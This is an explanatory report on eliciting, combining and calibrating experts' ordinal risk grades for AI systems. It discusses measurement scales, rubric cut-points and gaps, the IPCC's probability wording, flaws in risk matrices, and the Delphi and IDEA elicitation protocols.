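# Expert risk ratings for AI systems: eliciting, combining and calibrating ordinal grades

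## What is an ordinal risk rating, and what does calibration mean for it?

An ordinal risk rating is a label from an ordered set, such as negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic, or the letters A to F, that an expert assigns to a risk, an AI system or the company that develops it. Risk managers in other industries use such ratings routinely. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, count the tables that combine them among the most common tools for evaluating risk, and recommend them to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people. Ratings are even more attractive for AI because there are few past failures from which to compute a rate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that coarse bands suit AI risk better than exact probabilities, which would be falsely precise.

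A rubric is the set of written definitions of the grades, and a level description is the definition of one grade. The grades usually correspond to ranges of some quantity, such as a number of deaths or the probability of an accident. A cut-point is the value of that quantity at which one grade ends and the next begins. How a grade of "severe" can be used depends on the kind of scale it comes from. Calibration concerns whether "severe" is the right grade, and people in the field use the word for three different things.

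### Four kinds of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how freely we can change their numbers without losing what the numbers represent. Each row of the scheme includes everything in the rows above it and adds to it.

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Harmless changes to the numbers | Summary it first permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap | Most common value | Football players' numbers |
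| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Median | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a constant and adding another | Mean | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a constant | Coefficient of variation | Length, weight |

Risk grades are ordinal, which means that "severe" is worse than "substantial" by an unspecified amount. Adding numbers to the level descriptions can make the difference more precise, and the numbers tend to show that the steps are uneven. The research group MIT FutureTech published a rubric in which "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" reaches up to 1 million. The upper limit rises about ten-thousandfold between these two grades, whereas for financial loss it rises a hundredfold, from $100 million to $10 billion.

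Numbering the grades from 1 to 5 makes the steps between them look equal. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic, and computes an "expected severity" of 2.55. This calculation is only valid if the steps really are equal. One invented risk is certain to cause substantial harm, so its expected severity is 3. Another has a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophic harm, which gives 2.6. The first risk is rated worse, although it means at most 99 casualties and the second carries a 40% chance of more than a million deaths. If "catastrophic" is numbered 10 instead of 5, the grades stay in the same order, but the second risk scores 4.6 and is now rated worse. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle with units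 of length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so one should use only statistics that lead to the same conclusions in both.

Renumbering the grades doesn't change which one is the median, but the median is no better here. The gamble's median grade is "negligible" because more than half of its probability is on that grade. The median is a permissible statistic, but it still misses the 40% that a reader needs to know about.

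Stevens conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to "fruitful results", though they err to the extent that the steps are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that his scheme ignores decades of work on data analysis. Their objection has some force for a questionnaire whose steps are probably similar in size, but less for a severity scale on which one step can be a factor of a hundred or of ten thousand.

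Order alone is sometimes enough to choose a safeguard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that two models of the same risk can give very different estimates of expected damage per year and still rank the same safeguard as more valuable. But deciding whether a system has crossed a fixed limit on risk requires an estimate of the amount of risk.

### Severity, probability, risk and practice

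Experts use ordinal grades to rate at least four different things, and they can use the same word for all of them. If one expert calls a system "high risk" because an accident would be terrible and another calls it "low risk" because an accident is unlikely, they may not disagree about anything.

A severity grade describes how bad an outcome would be if it happened. MIT FutureTech's rubric covers ten types of harm, from injury to loss of privacy, and experts assign the highest grade that any of the ten reaches. Wisakanto and colleagues use six severity levels, from at least one death to at least 500 million deaths.

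The same framework has a separate scale for probability, with nine levels running from a chance of at least 1 in 10 down to practically impossible. Most levels span a factor of ten. Each refers to a stated period, such as one year or five, because the grade would have no definite meaning without one.

Many organisations then merge the probability and severity grades into one, using a risk matrix. One of the standard definitions that Koessler and Schuett cite treats risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The matrix used by Wisakanto and colleagues gives risk levels from 0 to 9. Level 4 includes both a chance of 1 in 10 or more of at least one death and a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of at least 3.5 million deaths. Someone who receives only the 4 cannot tell these two risks apart, and might want to respond to them quite differently. Merged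 grades also cannot simply be added. Koessler and Schuett warn that two risks in the lowest category do not necessarily equal one in the category above.

A grade for a developer's safety practices rates conduct, not an event. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades, which seven outside reviewers base largely on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These grades don't measure how dangerous a company's systems are, since a careful company may still build a dangerous system and a careless one may build a system too weak to do much harm. Test results can also be mistaken for measures of risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they target and what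 defences are in place.

Some researchers ask experts for severity and probability together without merging them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts spread 100 points over the five severity grades for each of 24 AI risks. Each answer is a probability distribution over ordinal grades, so it includes the 40% that the median leaves out.

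### Three demands under one name

For a distribution of that kind, calibration has its ordinary statistical meaning, which is that stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose an expert examines several hundred AI products and, for 100 of them, gives a 20% chance that the worst incident of the coming year will be "severe". The expert is calibrated if about 20 of those 100 products have a severe worst incident and the expert's other probabilities also match the observed frequencies. Scoring rules measure how good such probabilities are. No single case can show calibration, because a 20% forecast is compatible with either result. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as "calibrated real-world frequencies".

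People also call a scale calibrated when each grade corresponds to the range of probability or harm in its level description. A scale can fail this test before any expert uses it, because its descriptions can be inconsistent. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate each likelihood level with familiar events, and one example for the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is rolling a double six three times in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 46,656 (36 × 36 × 36), which belongs two bands lower. Assessors who rely on the dice example would therefore use the same label for a much lower probability than assessors who rely on the printed odds. Severity scales can have a subtler version of this problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "authoritarian lock-in", which shares the top grade with more than 1 million deaths, might be closer in gravity to more than 100 million deaths, in which case the grade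 covers two very different amounts of harm.

Finally, calibration can mean that assessors apply the scale consistently, so that a grade means the same thing whoever gives it and whenever they give it. Wisakanto and colleagues use "assessor calibration" to mean shared scales and examples that help assessors do this. Even a detailed rubric does not guarantee consistency. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts may have concentrated on different types of harm or imagined different routes to the same threshold. Their rubric also had no column for the risk to the welfare of AI systems themselves, so experts had to adapt the one on human and civil rights. Several reported that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgement of the risk.

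These demands can conflict. When assessors' estimates diverge, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare assumptions and then keep the highest remaining estimate, so as not to understate a danger. Every team that follows this rule treats disagreement the same way, but if the individual estimates are right on average, always keeping the highest will overstate the probability, and the grades will not match the frequencies. That may be reasonable where an underestimate would do far more harm than an overestimate, as long as readers know that the grade reflects an upper estimate.

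It is less confusing to reserve the word "calibration" for the match between probabilities and frequencies, and to say directly that ratings should also follow the level descriptions and that each level should keep the same meaning.

### A panel that agrees and is wrong

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or one rater at different times, give the same case the same grade. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the truth, so it is much easier to measure than any of the three demands, and easy to mistake for them.

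In a hypothetical example, five experts grade 400 customer-service chatbots for the chance that each will leak personal data within a year. Their rubric defines "low" as under 1% and "moderate" as 1% to 10%. All five grade every chatbot "low" and put the probability at 0.5%. They give the same answers a month later, so their ratings are perfectly reliable. By the end of the year, 32 of the chatbots (8%) have leaked data, compared with the 2 implied by the experts' estimate. The stated probability does not match the observed frequency, and the grade "low" does not match its definition, because on this evidence the chatbots belonged under "moderate".

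Experts can agree on a grade even when its meaning varies between them or changes over time. Suppose the five experts had written only the grade. One might think the chance is 0.5% and use "low" for anything under 1%, as the rubric requires. Another might think the chance is 4% and, having read the rubric carelessly, use "low" for anything under 5%. Both would write "low", though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. All five might also relax their cut-point together from one year to the next. They would still agree perfectly within each year, but the meaning of "low" would have changed.

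If two experts apply the same level description to the same case and give different grades, at least one of them is wrong. Poor reliability is therefore evidence of error, but good reliability does little to rule error out, because experts who have read the same papers and worked at the same few companies can easily share a mistake.

### Why AI risk grades rarely resolve

The chatbot panel had a year's results to check its grades against, but most AI risk grades that matter to policy never get such a check. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood insurance, where modellers can test their predictions against flood records. For AI, the modelled catastrophes have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose.

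Rarity alone makes calibration hard to check. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so it favours the second expert's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Smaller probabilities are much harder to test. Rejecting a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level of confidence would take about 3,000 independent years without the event.

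Pooling many risks is of limited help in checking the experts' calibration. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would still be about 15%. But the risks are not independent, because some overlap. In the study's example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Such overlap makes five years without a catastrophe more likely than 15%, and therefore even weaker evidence against the experts' ratings.

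Many grades are also conditional. Those 18 figures assume "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. The experts also graded the same risks assuming "pragmatic mitigations". At most one of these scenarios can happen, so at least half of the grades can never be checked against an outcome. Events may well fall between the two, with some safeguards in some places, and then it is debatable whether either set applies. A grade can also lead people to change the conditions it assumed. If a warning persuades a developer to fix a fault, the absence of an accident does not show that the warning was wrong.

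Classifying a harm after it has occurred may also require expert judgement. Deaths can be counted, but experts would have to judge whether a country has reached "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Attributing a harm to AI is uncertain too. Jackson and colleagues observe that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

Some grades can be checked against outcomes. Small privacy breaches and minor financial losses happen often enough to count, so a panel can test its probabilities for them, though doing well there doesn't prove that it can judge catastrophes. For grades that can't be checked this way, Jackson and colleagues suggest internal checks, such as testing how far a result moves when one uncertain input changes. They concede that a model can pass these checks and still misrepresent the real risk. With safety practices,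 one can verify that a company published a policy, but no later event can show that a grade of C+ was correct.

When no outcome is observed, a grade depends on what the expert believed beforehand and on the evidence about the case. The prior distribution is the set of probabilities the expert assigns to the grades before considering that evidence. The posterior distribution is the updated set. To calculate it, the expert multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that grade were the true one, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. An expert who starts at 80% "low" and 20% "high", then sees a test result three times as probable for a high-risk system as for a low-risk one, should move to about 57% "low" and 43% "high".

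## How should the grades be defined?

If an expert puts 57% on "low" and 43% on "high", readers learn very little unless they know what the two words cover. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how many grades to offer, whether to describe them in words or numbers, where to put the cut-points, and whether experts should judge each case on its own or against the others. Any of these decisions can change the ratings even if the experts' beliefs stay the same.

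### Levels and cut-points

With few grades, very different risks get the same label. If a probability scale runs from 1 in a million to certainty, three grades of equal width on a log scale would each span a factor of 100, and six would each span a factor of 10. More grades separate risks better, provided experts can tell neighbouring grades apart. An expert who can only narrow a probability to between 0.5% and 8% gains nothing from a scale that splits "1% to 10%" in two. Saeri and colleagues chose five severity levels so that the descriptions would be concrete enough to guide experts without overloading them. The number of grades can also affect how people spread probability over them, which matters for prior distributions.

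Cut-points should leave no gaps or overlaps between grades, but many scales meet that requirement. One sensible principle is to place cut-points where the response changes. If a company intends to halt a release at a 1% chance of serious harm, then 1% should be a cut-point, because a grade that runs from 0.1% to 5% would not show whether to halt. Another is to place them where they separate the cases being rated, since a scale on which every case gets the same grade is useless. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, notes that no scientific method exists for choosing the ranges in a risk matrix, and that many people simply use those in their company's best-practice documents.

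The same word can have very different cut-points in different studies, so without the definitions, a reader comparing probabilities of "catastrophe" may be comparing different events. "Catastrophic" physical harm starts at 1 million deaths in the MIT rubric, while Koessler and Schuett use the word loosely for harms such as several million deaths. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. They cite the stricter definition when explaining why the tournaments' probabilities for 2030 were much lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%.

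### Words, numbers or both

People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel natural and don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. Words can also hide disagreement among the people who write a report. The best evidence on the drawbacks of using words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its reports use a fixed list of terms, and a table gives the numerical meaning of each.

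Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. A control group saw only the sentences. A second group could click a button to open the translation table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the probability term in every sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

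| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed ranges, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers also differed widely, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the ranges cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. The table behind a button helped much less. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought a term allowed. For the four terms above, only 13.5% of these ranges fell wholly within the IPCC's definition in the group with the button, compared with 6.1% in the control group.

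Even with "less than 10%" in front of them, readers typically took "very unlikely" to mean 17%. The wording of the sentences may explain part of this. To balance the terms, the researchers had replaced "likely" with "unlikely" in some sentences, which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been" significant warming. Readers who lost track of the negatives may have answered about the opposite event. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because the researchers assigned the first 79 participants only to the two groups without printed ranges.

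A much larger study, however, found the same main result. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news brief on the survey, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

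Another remedy is to move the cut-points to match ordinary usage. Budescu and his collaborators asked the survey's American participants what the terms meant to them in daily life, calculated the cut-points that best fitted the answers, and tested them on the British and Australian responses. About 40% of the interpretations agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends using both remedies, with ranges that cover the whole scale without overlapping. In the IPCC's current ranges, everything above 90% counts as both "likely" and "very likely".

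Everyday usage is a poor guide for rare disasters, though. A panel may need to separate a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. If people take "very unlikely" to mean 17% or more, no ordinary word will do that reliably, so such grades need numbers. Words can also have side effects. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents in which some of the IPCC's terms made scientists seem divided or their predictions implausible.

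These experiments tested members of the public as readers, whereas experts on an AI risk panel use the rubric to give ratings and may well follow it more closely. But the volunteers with the button could also open the definitions with one click, so it seems wise to print the level descriptions beside every answer box instead of in an appendix. The event being rated also needs a definition. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the vague "most extreme hot nights" than in one about 4 metres of sea-level rise, though they caution that the two sentences also differ in other ways.

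### Absolute and relative standards

An absolute standard ties each grade to a fixed amount of risk. A relative standard compares cases with one another, as when a teacher gives the top fifth of a class an A. Suppose ten AI products have yearly chances of a serious data leak of 2%, 3% and so on up to 11%. An absolute rubric that defines "high" as above 5% puts six products in that grade, while a relative rubric that reserves "high" for the worst fifth puts two there. If every product's risk then halves, the absolute rubric leaves one product in "high" and the relative rubric still has two. Relative grades help an inspector decide where to go first, but they cannot show that the whole industry has improved.

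Saeri and colleagues asked experts for both absolute and comparative judgements. The experts graded each risk's severity on an absolute scale, and also picked the three risks that concerned them most, because governments have to make similar choices among risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity. The difference in standards may explain some of this gap, but so may the difference in raters, because experts graded severity only within their own specialities but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks.

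Even an absolute scale needs a baseline. One expert in the study described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who therefore receive fewer transplants. The expert estimated that this could cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, a range that includes the rubric's cut-point between "substantial" and "severe". But without the formula, the same patients might have needed an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, and some of them would have died anyway. The expert asked whether to count all the deaths or only those that would not have happened without the technology. The level descriptions don't specify which to count, so experts who made different assumptions could reach different grades from the same facts.

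### The MIT rubric as a worked case

Saeri and colleagues' rubric describes five levels for each of ten areas of harm. The researchers adapted these 50 descriptions from two existing frameworks. Four of the ten areas show the rubric's main features.

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most slight irregularities |
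| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
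| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The grades for financial loss have a gap: "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no grade. Property damage has the same gap. "Catastrophic" financial loss originally began at $10 billion. Six pilot testers from research, policy and industry, who said their thoughts aloud while completing the survey, found this threshold too low compared with the other levels. By some estimates, AI-related risks such as cybercrime already cost more than $10 billion a year. The researchers raised the threshold for "catastrophic" but left the upper bound of "severe" unchanged.

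The gap covers losses that experts might well expect. A risk that costs a little over $10 billion a year, like those that prompted the change, adds up to a little over $50 billion in the five years the study covers. One expert wrote that discrimination by AI would be difficult to keep below $20 billion a year. That amount falls in the gap if losses are counted annually, but over five years it adds up to $100 billion, which reaches the catastrophic threshold. The question asked about five years, but the level descriptions give no period.

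When an expert spreads 100 points over the grades, the gap between grades can change the headline result. Suppose an expert sees an 8% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 6% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The second range falls in the gap, so the expert has to assign its 6 points to an adjacent grade and reports either 8% or 14% for "catastrophic". The study highlights risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and its authors acknowledge that small changes in the grade descriptions could move a risk across that threshold.

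Saeri and colleagues decided against a sixth level because they thought it would burden the experts for little gain in precision. But they could have kept five levels and closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion. That grade would then have covered a thousandfold range of losses, but its range for deaths is already about ten times wider than that.

The higher threshold for "catastrophic" brought the financial and physical scales closer together. "Severe" starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies that one death is as bad as a loss of $1 million. At "catastrophic", one death originally corresponded to $10,000 and now corresponds to $100,000. The dollar equivalent of a death therefore still differs between the two grades, but by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

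The areas without numbers are harder to compare. Election interference is graded "minor", the same as a loss of $10,000, though many experts would surely consider it worse. Because a risk receives the highest grade it reaches in any area, the area whose description is easiest to meet can determine the risk's grade. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that fixing it would take a separate expert study.

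Some descriptions also depend on adjectives, which have the weaknesses that the IPCC experiments revealed. The word "systemic" appears in the descriptions of "minor", "severe" and "catastrophic" differential treatment. For human rights, the "minor" and "substantial" grades both refer to thousands of people, so experts have to distinguish "severe restrictions" from "major" violations. A six-person pilot can reveal a threshold that looks wrong to most participants, as this one did, but it is too small to show how consistently a large panel would read 50 descriptions.

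### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Combining a severity grade and a probability grade in a risk matrix creates more problems. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst possible loss, and each scale is divided into "low" and "high" at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk "high" if both grades are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

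| | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.51 (high) | 0.51 (high) | High | 0.26 |
| Risk B | 0.49 (low) | 1.0 (high) | Medium | 0.49 |

B's expected loss (probability times severity) is almost twice A's, yet anyone who follows the matrix will deal with A first. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, rather than relying on expected loss alone, would be even more worried about B.

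Adding cells makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them. Suppose each grade covers a factor of ten. A 9% chance of 90 deaths falls in the bands "1% to 10%" and "10 to 100 deaths". An 11% chance of 11 deaths falls in the same deaths band but one probability band higher, so it gets the higher rating, even though it has 1.2 expected deaths and the first risk has 8.1. Cells are rectangular, but the lines that join equally large risks cross them diagonally, so some cells always contain risks that belong on different sides of a line.

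The errors become systematic when severe events are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains in detail an example from Cox in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the cut-points stay at 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.375 has a frequency of 0.375, is rated "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, is rated "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.09. Every "low" hazard in this example has an expected loss of at least 0.125, and every "medium" one has less. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two grades wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the pattern to be common, because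 risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare.

The researchers tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order. All of them were rated "low" or "medium", which left few opportunities for error. Ranking errors appeared only after the researchers added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated "medium" with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an expected loss of 3 was rated "low". The real infections alone showed the loss of detail, since the largest risk rated "low" was about 1,000 times the smallest with that rating.

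Their test also shows how much the "true" risk can depend on the severity numbers. They assumed that each severity grade was ten times as bad as the one below, so Epstein-Barr virus, which had a "low" severity but was present in 90% of donors, carries 900 times the risk of HIV, which was present in one donor in a million. If each grade were instead 100 times as bad as the one below, HIV would carry slightly more risk. Replacing a matrix with multiplication does not help much if the severity numbers are guesses.

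Cox also objects to using the ratings to allocate money. Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk matrices*, say that matrices are commonly used to demonstrate that a control has worked. Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of a harm from 9% to 2%, and another cuts the chance of an equally bad harm from 1.1% to 0.9%. If the grades are divided at 1% and 10%, only the second safeguard changes the grade, although the first prevents 35 times as much expected harm.

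### When a coarse grade is enough

Matrices remain popular for reasons that Cox's mathematics does not address. They make risks easy to compare and prioritise, which is why Koessler and Schuett recommend them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values them for keeping workshops on track and presenting complex data concisely, and thinks the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep them, but only to aid discussion, not to make the decision.

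Julian Talbot replies to critics that studying a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs does not show how people use matrices in practice. That is a fair objection to a two-by-two example, and experienced assessors may notice when a rating looks wrong. But Cox found the same kind of reversal with fuel leaks under a United States military standard, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). Most papers in JPT's review also made the avoidable mistake of colouring cells inconsistently, so that some red cells, which require action, contained smaller risks than some yellow ones, which require monitoring.

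Thin evidence is a better argument for coarse grades because, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn, it makes exact probabilities falsely precise. It justifies reporting a range, but a range can be given in numbers, without a label that readers may misunderstand. Thin evidence does not justify combining two coarse grades in a table that can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Uncertainty about the inputs makes such errors harder to notice but does not prevent them.

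Grades are also convenient triggers for action. In Vatanpour and colleagues' scheme, red calls for immediate action, orange for attention and controls, yellow for monitoring, and green for nothing beyond current practice. People can agree on such rules before they know which risks will be affected, and a rule about a colour is easier to remember than one about a probability. But a trigger works only if its cut-point is in the right place and the rating is on the correct side of it. Near a cut-point, a coarse grade is no more robust than a number. If the cut-point is 1%, an estimate that moves from 0.9% to 1.1% changes the response.

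An organisation can keep the triggers and avoid most of the reversals by comparing risks on the underlying estimates before converting those estimates to grades. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a version of this for drinking water in Alberta, where assessors score frequency and consequence numerically and the product determines the position in the matrix. They think this would probably avoid worse-than-random results if the scores are valid. MIT's *Severity & Concern* plots the 24 AI risks as points, by expected severity and likelihood of significant harm, which preserves differences that a matrix would hide by sorting them into cells. Expected severity already includes the likelihood of each grade, so multiplying the two values, as in a matrix, counts likelihood twice.

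## How are experts asked for their judgement?

Once a rubric has defined the grades, the organisers of a panel have to choose how to collect them. Experts can answer alone or after hearing from one another. They can give a single grade, a probability for every grade, or a number that the organisers later convert into a grade. The same beliefs can lead to different grades depending on the method.

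Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that suitable experts are scarce, because meaningful estimates require people who understand both AI development and a field such as cybersecurity, and few do. They considered using forecasters with good track records as a partial substitute, though some doubted that general forecasting skill would carry over to such technical questions.

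### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without meeting. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. In the first round, each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the reasons, without names, and a summary of the answers, such as a chart of how many experts chose each grade. Each expert can then revise their answers. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing much, the organisers combine the final answers.

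In an ordinary meeting, people may defer to a senior colleague or go along with the majority. Saeri and colleagues used Delphi to study 24 AI risks. They expect it to reduce these effects and to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding. Suppose nine experts rate a chatbot's risk of leaking data as "low", and a tenth rates it "high" because she thought the question covered the chatbot's whole lifetime rather than one year. After reading the others' reasons, she can correct her rating even though her opinion of the chatbot hasn't changed.

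Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. An expert who sees that nine out of ten colleagues chose "low" may switch just to avoid being the exception. Asking experts to explain each change helps, because someone who has found a mistake can say what it was.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified form of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) recommends it to ecologists, who often have to make decisions with incomplete data. AI researchers have adopted the procedure from *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues.

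Each expert first studies the evidence and makes a private estimate, so that nobody starts from a colleague's figure. The group then discusses the estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and that the experts need not reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. Dissenters have less reason to give in because the group doesn't have to negotiate a single answer.

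IDEA also uses a standard four-part question for each quantity. The table applies it to an invented example: how many of 1,000 customer-service chatbots will leak personal data within a year?

| Part of the question | Example answer | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible value | 10 | The expert has to think of reasons why the number might be low |
| Highest plausible value | 100 | The expert also has to think of reasons why it might be high |
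| Best guess | 40 | The expert sets the limits before settling on a figure that might keep them too close together |
| Confidence that the true value lies between the limits | 70% | The expert doesn't have to stretch the range to fit a confidence level that someone else has chosen |

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this question for AI risks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and say that it reduces overconfidence. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than the expert expects. Asking for the limits of the range first also guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure that comes to mind.

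The last part matters because identical ranges can express different beliefs. The expert in the table sees a 30% chance that the true number is below 10 or above 100. A colleague who gives the same limits with 95% confidence sees only a 5% chance. If "moderate" means that 1% to 10% of the chatbots leak data, the first expert gives that grade a 70% probability and the colleague gives it 95%. The answers don't show how to divide the remainder between the lower and higher grades, so the organisers have to ask or make an assumption.

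### Agreement and accuracy

Experts who see each other's answers often move closer together, but not necessarily closer to the truth. For example, if five experts estimate a percentage whose true value is 40%, and they all move towards the middle of the group after the first round, they will agree more closely even though the middle of the group may be far from 40%.

| | Five estimates | Panel's average | Error of the panel's average | Average error of one expert |
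|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 20, 30, 50, 80 | 38 | 2 points | 22 points |
| Second round | 20, 25, 25, 30, 35 | 27 | 13 points | 13 points |

The typical expert became more accurate, but the panel's average became much less accurate. In the first round, some estimates were too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. In the second round, all five were too low. Anyone who claims that repeated rounds improve accuracy therefore needs to specify whether they mean the accuracy of the individual experts or of their combined answer.

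Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, write that structured approaches can improve the quality of judgements, although people who manage natural resources often rely on informal and largely untested ones. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and others as showing that the discussion in IDEA makes responses more accurate. This is a good reason to prefer IDEA to an unstructured meeting, but much weaker support for a panel's estimate of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, because nobody can check such an estimate in the same way.

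### Three ways to obtain a grade

Suppose an expert thinks a risk has a 35% chance of causing negligible harm over the next five years, a 10% chance of minor harm, 15% of substantial, 20% of severe and 20% of catastrophic. If the organisers ask her for one grade, she could honestly give three different answers. "Negligible" is the most likely outcome. "Substantial" is the median, because there is a 45% chance of less harm and a 40% chance of more. "Catastrophic" is the worst outcome that has at least a 10% chance. Two experts with these same beliefs could therefore give grades at opposite ends of the scale, so anyone who asks for one grade needs to say which of the three they want.

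Experts can also give the same grade when their beliefs differ. A colleague who is 80% sure of substantial harm and sees no chance of a catastrophe would also answer "substantial" if asked for the median. The shared grade would hide their most important disagreement, which is about the chance of a catastrophe.

Single grades save time. Saeri and colleagues used them to ask how vulnerable 14 industries and seven groups of people and organisations were to each risk, and how responsible each of those seven groups was for dealing with it. This required 28 judgements per risk, whereas asking for a probability distribution each time would have required 140 numbers.

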